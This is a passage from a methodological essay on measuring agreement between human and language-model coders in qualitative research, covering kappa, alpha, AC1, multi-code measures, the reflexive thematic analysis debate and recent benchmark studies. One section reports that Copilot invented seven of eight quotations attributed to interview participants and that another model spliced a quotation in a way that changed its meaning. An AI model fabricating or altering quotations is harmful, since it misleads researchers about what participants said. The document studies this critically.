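| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Positive agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Negative agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

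Kappa for the common code rises just enough to move from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, although the model applies *unpredictable hours* 50% more often than the human does. The model applies the rare code to nine times as many segments as the human does, and kappa nearly doubles.

Di Eugenio and Glass show a bigger effect in an example with lower agreement, where two coders match on 65 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.27 when one coder uses the label "accept" 55 times and the other 60 times, but 0.418 when the counts are 75 and 40. Scott's pi is 0.27 in both cases.

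Cohen suggested dividing kappa by the highest value that the coders' totals allow, a correction that researchers have largely forgotten, according to Silveira and Siqueira (2022) in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*. It would be a poor way to judge an LLM coder that overcodes. If the human codes 80 of 200 segments yes and the model codes 120 yes, they can match on at most 160. When they match on all 160, kappa is 0.615, the highest possible value, so the corrected value is a perfect 1 even though the model applied the code 40 more times than the human did.

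Alpha, PABAK and AC1 do not rise in this way. Like positive and negative agreement, they are the same whether the 40 disagreements are all in one direction or evenly split. To see that the model overcodes, a reader needs the number of segments each coder coded yes.

### Is the low value a mistake?

Zhao, Liu and Deng (2013), in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, analysed 22 coefficients and described 13 paradoxes and nine "abnormalities", which they traced to assumptions that few researchers had examined. They object mainly to the assumptions about chance agreement. On their view, kappa's baseline of 78% for *reluctance to ask* would make sense if the coders had deliberately decided many of the segments by lottery, but real coders try to be accurate and guess only when they can't decide. Nobody has to guess whether "They moved us onto the new rota app in March" expresses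 reluctance to ask, so it seems wrong to attribute two correct noes to luck.

But kappa does not require anyone to have guessed. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, describe its baseline, the agreement expected from two unrelated coders, as a benchmark. They point out that agreement cannot be very low when both coders rarely apply a code. If each applies it to 15% of the material, they will match on at least 70% of the material even if they never choose the same segment. For *reluctance to ask*, the lowest possible agreement is 75%, so 80% is a poor result however the coders arrived at it.

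Krippendorff replied to Zhao, Liu and Deng in 2013 that the supposed paradoxes came from misunderstanding what reliability is. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes his central example, in which two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but in different people, so the doctors agree on 998 people and kappa is about −0.001. Krippendorff calls the test "totally unreliable indeed" and says no sensible patient would accept treatment based on it.

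Gwet found this reply outrageous. Gwet argues that an agreement coefficient must be high whenever coders strongly agree, and that whether a test can detect a rare condition is a separate question requiring a different study design and different statistics. Gwet also reverses the example. If nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor finds just one healthy person, a different one for each doctor, they agree on 998 sick people but kappa is still about zero.

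The reversed example shows that kappa treats yes and no alike, but not that the value is wrong. The doctors never agreed that any particular person was healthy, which matters to anyone using the test to rule out the disease. If only the total number of matches matters, percent agreement is enough.

The two sides of this dispute define reliability differently. In *Do Not Force Agreement*, Feng and Zhao (2016) treat it as the coders' ability to give consistent results, whereas Krippendorff, whom they are answering, defines it as the ability to rely on the data. Equally skilled coders can produce data that are reliable in one case and unreliable in another. Suppose two coders are each right about 90% of segments, whether or not the code applies, and make their errors independently. They agree on 82% of segments regardless of how common the code is. If the code applies to half of the segments,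 kappa is 0.64, but if it applies to 1%, kappa is 0.07. The coders are equally skilled in both cases, as Feng and Zhao would point out. But with the rare code, each coder wrongly applies it to a tenth of the segments that lack it, so about 92% of the segments each one marks are mistakes. A researcher who collected those segments to write about the theme would be reading mostly irrelevant material, so the low kappa fairly reflects how unreliable the data are.

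Krippendorff also argues that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. This applies to the raters who gave 14 models the same score. They may be excellent judges, but they never had to recognise a model that deserved a different score. Feng and Zhao respond that high agreement can occur with low alpha even when the data meet Krippendorff's own test for sufficient information. This is to be expected, because alpha can be low for two reasons. The sample may contain too few instances of a code to show whether coders can recognise it, in which case the interval will be wide, or it may contain plenty and the coders may keep choosing different codes.

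### What AC1 measures

AC1 has become a popular alternative to kappa. Vach and Gerke count 3 references to Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021, and mention a letter to a journal that criticised researchers for using kappa rather than AC1. They object that AC1 measures something different from kappa, because its baseline for a yes/no code is the *disagreement* expected between two unrelated coders, which falls as the code becomes rarer.

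Gwet assumes that coders guess less when one answer dominates. That may be true of an easy code, but a theme can be both rare and difficult. *Reluctance to ask*, for example, is hard to code because people tend to express it indirectly, so we can't infer from its rarity how often the coders were unsure.

If two coders each applied *reluctance to ask* to 25 segments at random, their expected AC1 would be 0.72. The coders in the table, who read the text, reached 0.74. PABAK has a similar problem, with 0.56 expected for the random coders and 0.60 for the real ones. Menzner and Leidner confirm that both coefficients can be positive when coders choose independently from the same skewed distribution. In a more extreme example from Vach and Gerke, two coders each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as those totals permit, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

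The rarer a code is, the less AC1 depends on whether the coders find the same instances. Artstein describes a task in which about 200 of the more than 19,000 words in a text were in passages about the renaming of a gene. If two people each marked 200 words and had none in common, they would still agree on about 98% of the text. AC1 would be 0.98 and kappa slightly below zero. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also notes that AC1 is very close to observed agreement when the coders agree on only one of the two answers.

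Silveira and Siqueira nevertheless rank PABAK, which they call G, as the best coefficient, with AC1 close behind. They calculated ten coefficients for every possible two-by-two table with up to 68 items, 1,028,789 tables in all, and argue that lopsided tables are typical in research. Their survey shows how each coefficient behaves, but it cannot settle which one is right, because that depends on what a coefficient ought to show. Their first test compared the coefficients with intuitions about how much agreement a table contains, and Krippendorff disputes those intuitions.

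Researchers often choose AC1 because their labels are skewed, then describe the result in Landis and Koch's words, which were meant for kappa. Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, because AC1 is usually higher than kappa. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test set for video models, is an example of the practice. A second annotator rechecked quality decisions, most of which were "acceptable". AC1 ranged from 0.782 for surgery videos to 0.947 for sports, and *AnyGroundBench* calls this "substantial to near-perfect". The annotators agreed on 83% of decisions for the surgery videos. If each decision was yes or no, that percentage and the AC1 of 0.782 imply a Scott's pi between about 0.1 and 0.3, which would count as "slight" or "fair".

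### An experiment with bars

The dispute would be easier to settle if we knew how much of the coders' agreement came from guessing. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, base much of their case against kappa and alpha on a 2022 experiment designed to measure this. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers set the lengths, so they knew every right answer, and they arranged the bars so that people would have to guess only between the longest and the second longest.

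Two people who both guess between two bars are as likely to agree on the wrong one as on the right one. The researchers therefore doubled the number of wrong agreements to estimate the agreement due to guessing. They subtracted this from observed agreement and called the rest true reliability. From 9,950 pairs of judgements they assembled 384 rating sessions of 100 pairs each, which differed in the number of categories, difficulty and how evenly the right answers were spread.

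They compared seven coefficients with true reliability across the sessions, using a directional r-squared, which is the squared correlation with its plus or minus sign kept. A value of 1 would mean that a coefficient ranked and spaced the sessions perfectly:

| Coefficient | Directional r-squared with true reliability |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.72 |
| S | 0.69 |
| Perreault and Leigh's index (the square root of S) | 0.60 |
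| Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.31 |

True reliability averaged 0.56. On average, percent agreement overestimated it by 13 percentage points, while pi, kappa and alpha underestimated it by about 32. The spread of the right answers explains much of the underestimate. Pi, kappa and alpha averaged about 0.37 in sessions where the right answers were evenly balanced, but only about 0.04 where 99% of them were the same, even though true reliability hardly changed.

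The result is weaker evidence against kappa than it looks, because the definition of true reliability favours percent agreement. True reliability is percent agreement minus a correction that averaged 13 points, so the two were bound to be closely related. It also measures the raters' skill. Raters who misjudge a tenth of the bars are equally skilled whether the rarer answer is right half the time or 1% of the time, but in the second case most of their labels for the rarer answer will be wrong. Kappa and alpha fall for that reason, as they did for the imagined coders who were right 90% of the time.

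The experiment does provide good evidence against taking "corrected for chance" literally, because none of these formulas measured how often people really guessed. The baselines of pi, kappa and alpha tended to be higher in sessions where people had guessed less, with a directional r-squared of −0.15. AC1's baseline was little better, at 0.08. Feng and Zhao had defended AC1 in 2016 on the grounds that its baseline was strongly correlated with difficulty, but in the experiment the two were almost unrelated.

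The comparison between coding themes and judging bars has limits. Every bar has a definite length, but readers can reasonably differ over whether "you don't like to keep asking" expresses reluctance or just politeness. When two judges agree on a wrong answer about a bar, it is usually a coincidence. But when a person and an LLM coder make the same mistake about a remark, they may well have misread it for the same reason, so doubling the number of shared mistakes would not measure guessing.

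Coders' expectations also affect what they notice. The researchers varied how common each answer was unpredictably and did not tell the raters, so the raters could not learn to expect one. But someone who has read forty interviews and seen a theme twice will expect it to be absent from the next page and may overlook it. The researchers acknowledged that visual judgements do not represent all coding tasks. The experiment is reasonable evidence that kappa and alpha underrate coders' skill when one answer dominates, but it has little bearing on whether two coders will find the same rare passages in an interview.

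### What to report for a rare theme

The most useful thing to publish is the two-by-two table for each code, because readers can calculate every coefficient in this section from its four numbers. For *reluctance to ask*, a study could report that the person and the model each applied the code to 25 of 200 segments, five of them the same, with positive agreement of 0.20, negative agreement of 0.89 and a kappa of 0.09 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.34). Di Eugenio and Glass thought separate positive and negative figures for every code were too many to be helpful, and preferred to report Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and PABAK together. When the codebook is long, that is a good reason to leave the separate figures out of the main text, but not out of an appendix.

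Positive agreement should usually count most when the study is about the theme being coded. Negative agreement matters more when the absence of a code is itself a finding. Menzner and Leidner compare this second case to two engineers ticking possible defects on an aircraft inspection checklist. Nearly all the boxes should stay empty, and it matters that both engineers had good reason to leave them empty.

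A single average for the whole codebook can hide how well coders agree on a rare theme. Most segments lack most codes, so two coders will often agree that a code is absent, and adding irrelevant codes to the list increases the number of these agreements. Menzner and Leidner show that a coefficient for several codes together, calculated with pooled rates as in Scott's pi, is an average of the separate coefficients weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of segments a code applies to. A code that applies to 2% of segments therefore gets less than a twelfth of the weight of one that applies to half. With AC1's baseline, rare codes get more weight instead.

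When a sample contains too few instances of a code, researchers may add segments that the model has already coded yes. This gives them more positive cases to examine, but it also changes the prevalence and therefore kappa. Erdmann and colleagues list nonrandom sampling among the common errors in agreement studies because it can substantially bias the estimate. Researchers who add segments this way need to report it and weight the segments back to their proportions in the full material before calculating a coefficient for that material.

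Changing which documents a study includes can raise one agreement coefficient and lower another. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four language-model systems looked for thresholds in the debt agreements described in companies' annual filings. When the researchers changed the rule for which documents counted, kappa rose for all six pairs of systems, by 0.008 to 0.016, while AC1 fell for all six, by 0.004 to 0.009. The share of positive filings had moved closer to one half, which lowered the estimate of chance agreement used in kappa and raised the one used in AC1.

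This is a good reason to follow Menzner and Leidner's advice and name the main coefficient in advance. For *reluctance to ask*, the choice is between 0.09, 0.60 and 0.74, all calculated from the same 200 segments. If a researcher tries all three and reports the highest, readers will compare 0.74 with thresholds as if it had been the only test, even though it is no better evidence that the model can recognise the theme. Zhao and colleagues recommend picking two or more coefficients whose defects do the least harm in a given situation. That is sensible if the researcher chooses them before seeing the results, based on the expected prevalence and the purpose of the study. After seeing the results, a researcher could justify almost any choice that way. *Move Fast and Mend Things* avoids the problem by reporting percent agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, including the kappas of zero.

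## Can interpretive themes be scored for agreement at all?

Kappa and alpha require two coders to label the same segments using the same list of codes. In inductive coding, each coder chooses the segments and creates the codes. Suppose two people code the home-care interviews without a codebook. One marks "My manager's good about it, she'll swap things if she can" and calls it *dependence on goodwill*. The other marks only the second half of the sentence and calls it *informal flexibility*. They may have noticed the same thing or two different things, and comparing the labels doesn't show which.

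Inductive coders can produce almost as many codes as there are segments. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,000 quotations from interviews and reviews, each with a human-assigned code. There were 680 different codes in all, and 94 among the 100 quotations set aside for testing. With labels this varied, two coders would rarely choose the same words even if they understood every quotation the same way.

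To score agreement on interpretive themes, researchers must first make the human and model codings comparable, and each way of doing so leaves part of the analysis untested.

### Giving the model a finished codebook

The simplest solution is for people to develop the codes and write the codebook, and for the model to apply it. Both then choose from the same list, so the researcher can calculate kappa. But people have done the interpretive work before the model starts. A high kappa shows that the model can recognise *dependence on goodwill* once somebody has defined it, but not whether the model would have come up with the idea. It also can't reveal anything the people missed, because the model has no code for it.

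In *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education* (2026), two researchers started with 22 codes drawn from theories of why people accept new technology. After coding five interviews, they added three more, including one for teachers who used the tools because they had to, without thinking any better of them. That code became the basis of a theme. An LLM coder working from the original 22 codes could have agreed with both researchers on all of them and never recorded this reluctant use.

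### Matching two lists of themes

Researchers can instead let the model develop its own themes and then compare them with the human ones, sometimes by hand. De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, had GPT-4o reanalyse interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder, which Dunn and colleagues had published in 2020. The model coded one interview at a time, merged duplicate codes and grouped the rest into eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners who worked with them. De Paoli then found counterparts for nine of the eleven Dunn themes in the comparison.

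Some of these matches are close, such as *normalizing parenting* with *normalization of parenting struggles*. Others are generous, such as *lack of insight* with *professional support challenges*, which is about the difficulties practitioners face in their work. De Paoli did the matching alone, using the labels and some of the descriptions, and acknowledges that experts or software could do it better. A second judge would make the matching less dependent on one person's judgment, but both judges could agree on a match between themes that rest on different passages. Broad themes are also easy to match. *Support systems and community*, for example, would fit almost any study of parents under strain. Researchers could test for this by mixing in themes from an unrelated study and counting how many the judges match.

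Software can match human themes to model themes using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Bai and Finkelstein (2026), in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, used this method on 48 interviews from three studies that asked patients about systems for doing rehabilitation exercises at home. Three models each developed themes by five workflows. A program converted every theme description into 768 numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between each human theme and each model theme, which measures how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. It then found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity and matched any leftover themes to their nearest neighbour. Mean similarity ranged from 0.84 to 0.89.

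Those means are less impressive than they look because poor matches also score high. One human theme was about patients monitoring their own heart rate and oxygen levels. The models' matching themes scored 0.89, 0.94 and 0.96 against it, but themes about other subjects, such as learning to use the system or finding room for the equipment, scored between 0.75 and 0.80. These three pairs are too few to establish a baseline. If 0.77 were typical of mismatched themes within one study, though, a mean of 0.89 would be about halfway from that baseline to a perfect score, and 0.84 less than a third of the way. The true baseline would be higher still because the program picks the most similar pairs.

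The mean also hides large differences in how many themes the models found. For the patients with interstitial lung disease, the human analysts had seven themes. One model produced three and scored 0.866, while another produced 27 and scored 0.868. Bai and Finkelstein acknowledge that similarity does not capture interpretive depth, and they list a comparison between human teams as future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether two good analysts would score higher than 0.89.

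A similarity score probably reflects a theme's topic more than its claim. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* distinguishes a theme, which has a central idea, from a summary of everything people said about a topic. "Managers' flexibility makes the job bearable" and "managers' flexibility keeps workers in their debt" would probably score as similar because they share a topic and several words, although they support different conclusions about the job.

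Human readers may not value closeness to a human reference. Parfenova and colleagues asked three qualitative researchers to code 15 sentences, then to rate each other's codes, the codes from six models and the reference codes. The researchers often preferred human codes that differed from the reference, and they gave low ratings to some model codes that were closer to it. The sample was tiny and the models were small, so the result is weak evidence about current systems, but it is still a reason not to treat similarity to the reference as a measure of quality.

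### Where a segment begins and ends

Coders who choose their own passages must also agree on what to mark, which content analysts call unitizing. Two coders might both apply *support from manager* to the home-care passage, but one marks the whole sentence about the manager and the other marks only "she'll swap things if she can".

If the researcher counts sentences, the coders agree on all four and kappa is 1. If the researcher counts words, the first coder marked 11 of the passage's 45 words and the second marked six of those 11. They agree on 40 words, and kappa is 0.64. If a match requires the same first and last word, the coders have no match. Krippendorff devised versions of alpha for this problem that use the lengths of the stretches where the coders' markings overlap and where they don't.

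Scoring agreement word by word also makes a sample look larger than it is. A coder who marks an eleven-word sentence makes one decision, not eleven, so a confidence interval that treats each word as independent will be much too narrow.

Dividing the text in advance removes most of these difficulties, but it prevents the researcher from testing whether the coders would have picked out the same passages. That question arises whenever a model selects its own quotations. De Paoli's model extracted 273, and De Paoli found 20 of them among the quotations in Dunn's article. The overlap is hard to interpret because authors publish only a few illustrative quotations from the material they coded. Coders who choose the same passage may still interpret it differently. In one shared quotation, a parent places herself at the opposite end of a scale from her own mother. Dunn and colleagues coded it as *lack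 of parenting model*, within a theme about trauma, whereas the model coded it as *parenting reflection and experience*.

### Several codes on one segment

A segment can fit several codes. "I never know before Thursday what I'm working the week after, so I can't book the childminder" is about both *unpredictable hours* and *childcare problems*. If the model applies only the first code, it is partly right, and the researcher must decide how much credit to give.

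Hamming agreement is the share of codes in the codebook on which the coders made the same yes/no decision. It counts a code that neither coder applied as a match. Jaccard similarity ignores those codes and divides the number of codes that both coders applied by the number that at least one of them applied. MASI (measuring agreement on set-valued items) leaves the Jaccard score unchanged if the coders applied identical sets of codes. Otherwise, it multiplies the score by two thirds if one set contains the other, and by one third if the sets overlap but neither contains the other. Subtracting any of these measures from 1 gives a distance that the researcher can use to calculate Krippendorff's alpha.

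The table shows the results for that sentence when the human applied *unpredictable hours* and *childcare problems*. The codebook has either four codes or the same four plus six that neither coder used.

| Model's codes | Hamming, 4 codes | Hamming, 10 codes | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unpredictable hours, childcare problems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| unpredictable hours | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
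| unpredictable hours, reluctance to ask | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| reluctance to ask | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last row the coders have no code in common, yet with ten codes their Hamming agreement is 0.70. Menzner and Leidner compare this to people looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. The viewers may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will agree that it shows no other, so adding more animals to the list of options makes them look more reliable.

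Correcting for chance removes this effect if the baseline uses each code's pooled rate, as Scott's pi does. The coefficient for the whole codebook is then the weighted average mentioned in the previous section:

pooled coefficient = sum of (weight × coefficient) / sum of weights, where weight = 2p(1 − p)

The pooled coefficient is an average of the codes' coefficients, each weighted by the disagreement expected by chance on that code. The weight depends on p, the share of segments to which coders apply the code. *Unpredictable hours* has a coefficient of 0.60, and its p of one half gives it a weight of 0.50. *Reluctance to ask* has a coefficient of 0.09, and its p of one eighth gives it a weight of 0.22. The pooled coefficient is 0.44, although the plain average is 0.34. A code that nobody uses has a p of 0 and a weight of 0, so adding it doesn't change the pooled coefficient.

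Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with three people who labelled four news sentences using a list of 31 kinds of bias, 20 of which nobody chose. Removing those 20 lowered raw Hamming agreement from 0.914 to 0.758 and AC1 from 0.903 to 0.646. The pooled coefficient was 0.232 both times, an average of values ranging from 1 for *faulty analogy* to −0.125 for *political bias*. They advise researchers to state whether the list was fixed before coding began and whether every coder was expected to consider every code, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the coders rejected an unused code or overlooked it.

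Jaccard and MASI give no credit for codes that neither coder applied, but neither measure corrects for chance on its own. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who ignored the content had an average MASI similarity of 0.79 when they applied each code 80% of the time, and 0.35 when they applied each code 20% of the time. A study that reports only MASI therefore needs a chance baseline, just as one that reports only percent agreement does.

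The pooled coefficient also treats each code separately. This matters for themes because it ignores which codes appear together. The researcher in the first section noticed that *unpredictable hours*, *support from manager* and *reluctance to ask* kept appearing together, and concluded that flexibility works as a personal favour. A model could score reasonably well on each of these codes and still miss many of the passages where all three appear.

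### The objection to measuring agreement

So far the difficulty has been how to measure agreement. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists who developed reflexive thematic analysis, argue that in their kind of research there is no reason to want it. Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, divide thematic analysis into three families:

- **Coding reliability** approaches use a fixed codebook and several independent coders, and treat agreement as a main sign of quality. Researchers settle on themes early and then look for evidence of them.
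- **Codebook** approaches, such as framework analysis, also use a structured list, often so that a team can share the work and meet a deadline. Researchers may revise the list as they go and do not usually measure agreement.
- **Reflexive** approaches use no codebook. One person can do the whole analysis, and themes are its result, not its starting point.

In reflexive thematic analysis, the researcher's own perspective is a resource. Braun and Clarke give the example of a study of foreign domestic workers in Hong Kong. Its lead researcher, Ho, reflected on having employed such workers and on having been a junior nurse, and used these reflections to think about what participants left unsaid. Another researcher would have produced a different analysis. Braun and Clarke argue that if the researcher is supposed to shape the result, demonstrating that coding is reliable and free of bias is "illogical,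 incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

They add two practical criticisms in the University of Auckland's guide. A high agreement score may only show that "two researchers have been trained to code data in the same way". Codebooks also often produce rather superficial codes, because several people must be able to apply them in the same way.

Krippendorff partly shares the first criticism, as his warnings about undocumented training show. The second is an empirical claim for which the guide offers no data, but it is plausible. If two coders keep disagreeing about *reluctance to ask*, the quickest remedy is to restrict the code to people who say outright that they don't like asking. Kappa will rise, but the code will miss everyone who only hinted at their reluctance.

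The philosophical argument is harder to assess because it depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If a passage supports several defensible readings, agreement cannot show that one of them is correct. Krippendorff would accept that, since he separates reproducibility from accuracy. But he wants data that other people could reproduce, and a reflexive researcher does not, so neither position refutes the other.

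Reflexive researchers sometimes ask a second person to read the material for reasons other than measuring agreement. In *When Antibiotics Are Refused* (2026), a study of patients and healthcare providers in Jordan, a second researcher read six early transcripts, and the team used differences between the two readings to question its assumptions. The team did not calculate an agreement statistic. Journal reviewers should suspect conceptual confusion when researchers report such a statistic in a study they call reflexive, according to a University of Auckland checklist.

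O'Connor and Joffe defend agreement checks in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, partly because the checks make coding more systematic and easier to explain to others. They also value the discussion that the checks start within a team, much the same benefit that the antibiotics researchers got from a second reader. A team can have that discussion without calculating a coefficient, but a low value for a particular code shows where to begin.

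McDonald and colleagues take a position between the two. They consider measuring agreement useful when several people must apply codes consistently or when the codes themselves are the result, but much less useful when coding is a step towards themes that the researchers will develop through discussion. They found that only about one in nine qualitative papers from 2016 to 2018 in their field, the study of how people use computers, reported inter-rater reliability.

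Some teams measure agreement only among the people who wrote the codebook, to show that they worked consistently with each other. In *Inter-coder agreement in qualitative coding*, Halpin (2024) thinks statistics are inappropriate for that purpose and risk "creating the illusion of rigor", because the result does not show whether outsiders could apply the codes. An LLM coder is an outsider, so this objection does not apply to comparing it with the team.

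### The 2025 statement against generative AI

In December 2025 *Qualitative Inquiry* published *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a statement by 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries. They argue that reflexive analysis requires a "subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher" and that generative AI therefore has no place in any phase of it, including initial coding. Glessmer (2026) lists their three reasons: AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research needs to be done by people, and AI harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content.

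The first two grounds need different evidence, though they are easy to confuse. A sufficiently good analysis by a model would at least count against the claim that models cannot make meaning. But the quality of the model's output is irrelevant if reflexive analysis simply is a person's engagement with the material.

Several replies address the first ground. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, argues that researchers who use these tools carefully are already finding evidence against it. De Paoli proposes that researchers set aside whether machines understand and ask whether a person working with a model can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. Alan Turing did something similar in 1950 when he replaced "Can machines think?" with a test of how a machine performs. De Paoli thinks the reanalysis of Dunn's interviews was good enough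 to keep the question open, but does not think it was better than the original.

Other critics accept many of the signatories' concerns but object to the blanket rejection. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejection could cut qualitative research off from wider developments, and favour critical and ethically responsible use. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?*, point out that "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which researchers can run and configure on their own computers. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but asks who has authority over the interpretation, distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis in which a person stays in charge and uses AI along the way.

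Greenhalgh's distinction is a better answer to the second ground than any demonstration of good output could be. The signatories can respond that Greenhalgh underestimates coding. For Braun and Clarke, researchers immerse themselves in the material and begin to develop themes by coding it, so someone who delegates coding gives up part of the interpretation along with the tedious work. The disagreement is therefore about whether a researcher who reads a model's codes can still do the thinking that coding would have required. Measuring agreement between the model and a human coder would not settle this, because the question is about the effect on the researcher.

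Both sides have nevertheless used comparisons between AI and human themes as evidence. Before the statement appeared, Jowsey and others had tested Microsoft's Copilot on five published datasets, including Dunn's. As De Paoli describes the test, Copilot produced eight themes for Dunn's interviews, all of them about parents and none about practitioners. De Paoli blames the test's design, because the researchers gave Copilot the whole dataset and asked for every phase of the analysis in one prompt. But if two good analysts can reach different themes, comparing AI themes with the published ones gives only weak evidence that Copilot failed or that De Paoli's model succeeded.

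The same test produced stronger evidence from quotations, because whether a participant said something is a matter of fact in any research tradition. Copilot gave eight quotations from Dunn's interviews, but it had invented seven and altered one. De Paoli checked 21 of the new model's quotations and traced all of them to the transcripts, though the model had shortened four. In one of these, a practitioner complains that parents get no childcare during group therapy and adds that it is a basic thing to provide. The model joined the two parts without marking the cut, to give "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli considers such quotations acceptable, but this one could be taken to mean that no childcare is needed.

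### When a coefficient is a meaningful criterion

The name of a study's method is an unreliable guide to whether its themes can be scored for agreement. *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education* says it calls its approach codebook analysis because it reports Cohen's kappa, which reflexive analysis rejects. But Braun and Clarke classify kappa with coding reliability approaches, and codebook researchers usually do without it. A better guide is what the study claims and what the researchers would do if two coders disagreed.

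Agreement matters most when the claim is a count or a comparison. If a study reports that 60% of night staff described *unpredictable hours*, readers will assume that another careful coder would have found about the same number. This applies to content analysis, most deductive coding, and studies described as reflexive that still report such percentages. When coders disagree in such a study, someone has to correct a label or rewrite a definition.

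The case for scoring agreement is nearly as strong for codebook research in which a team or a model divides up the material, because a theme should not depend on who coded which interview. But the researchers still have to defend the themes by showing the passages that support them and discussing those that do not fit.

Codes that require inference are harder to judge. Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, coded what engineering and physics students mentioned in their written reflections and how deeply they reflected on it. One student wrote about treating Leah, who had eaten bad shrimp. The researchers knew that Leah was an orange used as the patient in a class exercise. A model given only the text would lack this fact and might misjudge the reflection. If a person and a model disagree here, the cause is the missing fact,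 which the researchers can add to the prompt, rather than two defensible readings of the passage. A low coefficient is useful here if someone reads the disagreements to find their cause.

An agreement coefficient is the wrong criterion for a reflexive analysis that claims a particular reading is illuminating, whether the second coder is a person or a model. A high value would not show that the reading is good, and a researcher who tried to raise it might have to drop the most original codes. But a reflexive researcher may still use a model for a narrower task, such as finding every passage that mentions childcare. Two people could largely agree on which passages do, so the researcher can check a sample for missed passages before interpreting the rest.

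## How closely do language models agree with human coders?

When a codebook offers a few clearly defined codes, the best models agree with human coders almost as closely as human coders agree with each other. Agreement is often low for codes that are rare or need interpretation, although human coders sometimes agree no better on those. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report coefficients ranging from just below zero for a single code to above 0.9 for a whole codebook. Differences between models explain some of this range, and differences in the tasks and in how agreement was measured explain much of the rest.

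### Choosing one main need

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* reports the highest agreement with human coders. KoboToolbox, a data collection platform for aid organisations that has its own AI coding feature, ran this benchmark with researchers from McGill and Harvard. It used 150 synthetic interview answers in which refugees describe needs that aid had not met. Coders chose the main need in each answer from nine codes, such as food, physical safety and "other".

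Two experienced people coded all 150 answers independently. They disagreed on eight, which gave an alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled these to produce the reference coding. In April 2026 the team tested 20 models in 46 configurations. Each configuration coded every answer seven times, and the team took its most frequent choice as its answer.

Alpha ranged from 0.169 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.922 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32 of the 46 configurations reached 0.80. The human alpha of 0.938 measures agreement between two coders, whereas each model was compared with the settled reference, so the figures aren't directly comparable. If the lead researcher settled each disagreement by siding with one of the coders, a coder differed from the reference on four answers on average. Gemini differed on about 11. This comparison favours the coders, because their own coding went into the reference.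 It would have been fairer to compare the models with a third person who coded the answers independently.

Most mismatches by the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, were mild. The human coders had also rated how relevant every other code was to each answer, so the researchers could judge how serious each mismatch was. The model matched the reference in 92.6% of its codings. In 6.6%, it chose a need that the speaker had presented as important but secondary, and in 0.9%, it chose something absent from the answer.

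The task was also tidier than coding in most interview research. Researchers specified a primary need for nearly every answer before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, whereas a real speaker may have three equal needs or none. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the models tested, but its alpha of 0.853 showed no obvious advantage.

### Rare codes in a focus group

*Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower agreement on a transcript of a real focus group, in which seven people with long-term health conditions discussed a proposed AI tool for encouraging physical activity. The transcript had 124 participant segments, and coders decided whether each of ten codes applied to each segment, for a total of 1,240 decisions. A panel of three researchers produced the reference coding. Two other researchers coded the same transcript without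 seeing the panel's coding or the models' output. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and QualiGPT, a tool built on ChatGPT, also coded it.

The models' kappas against the panel were between 0.31 and 0.35. The two people scored 0.25 and 0.42, so the models fell between them. The averages for each code show that the models and the people mostly had trouble with the same codes:

| Code | Mean kappa, two people | Mean kappa, three models |
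|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data concerns | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Consent and transparency | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Need for personalisation | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Care fragmentation | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Positive peer support | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Patient expertise | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Trust and mistrust | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| System integration | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Collaborative involvement of patients | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Human and AI interactions in healthcare | 0.11 | 0.50 |

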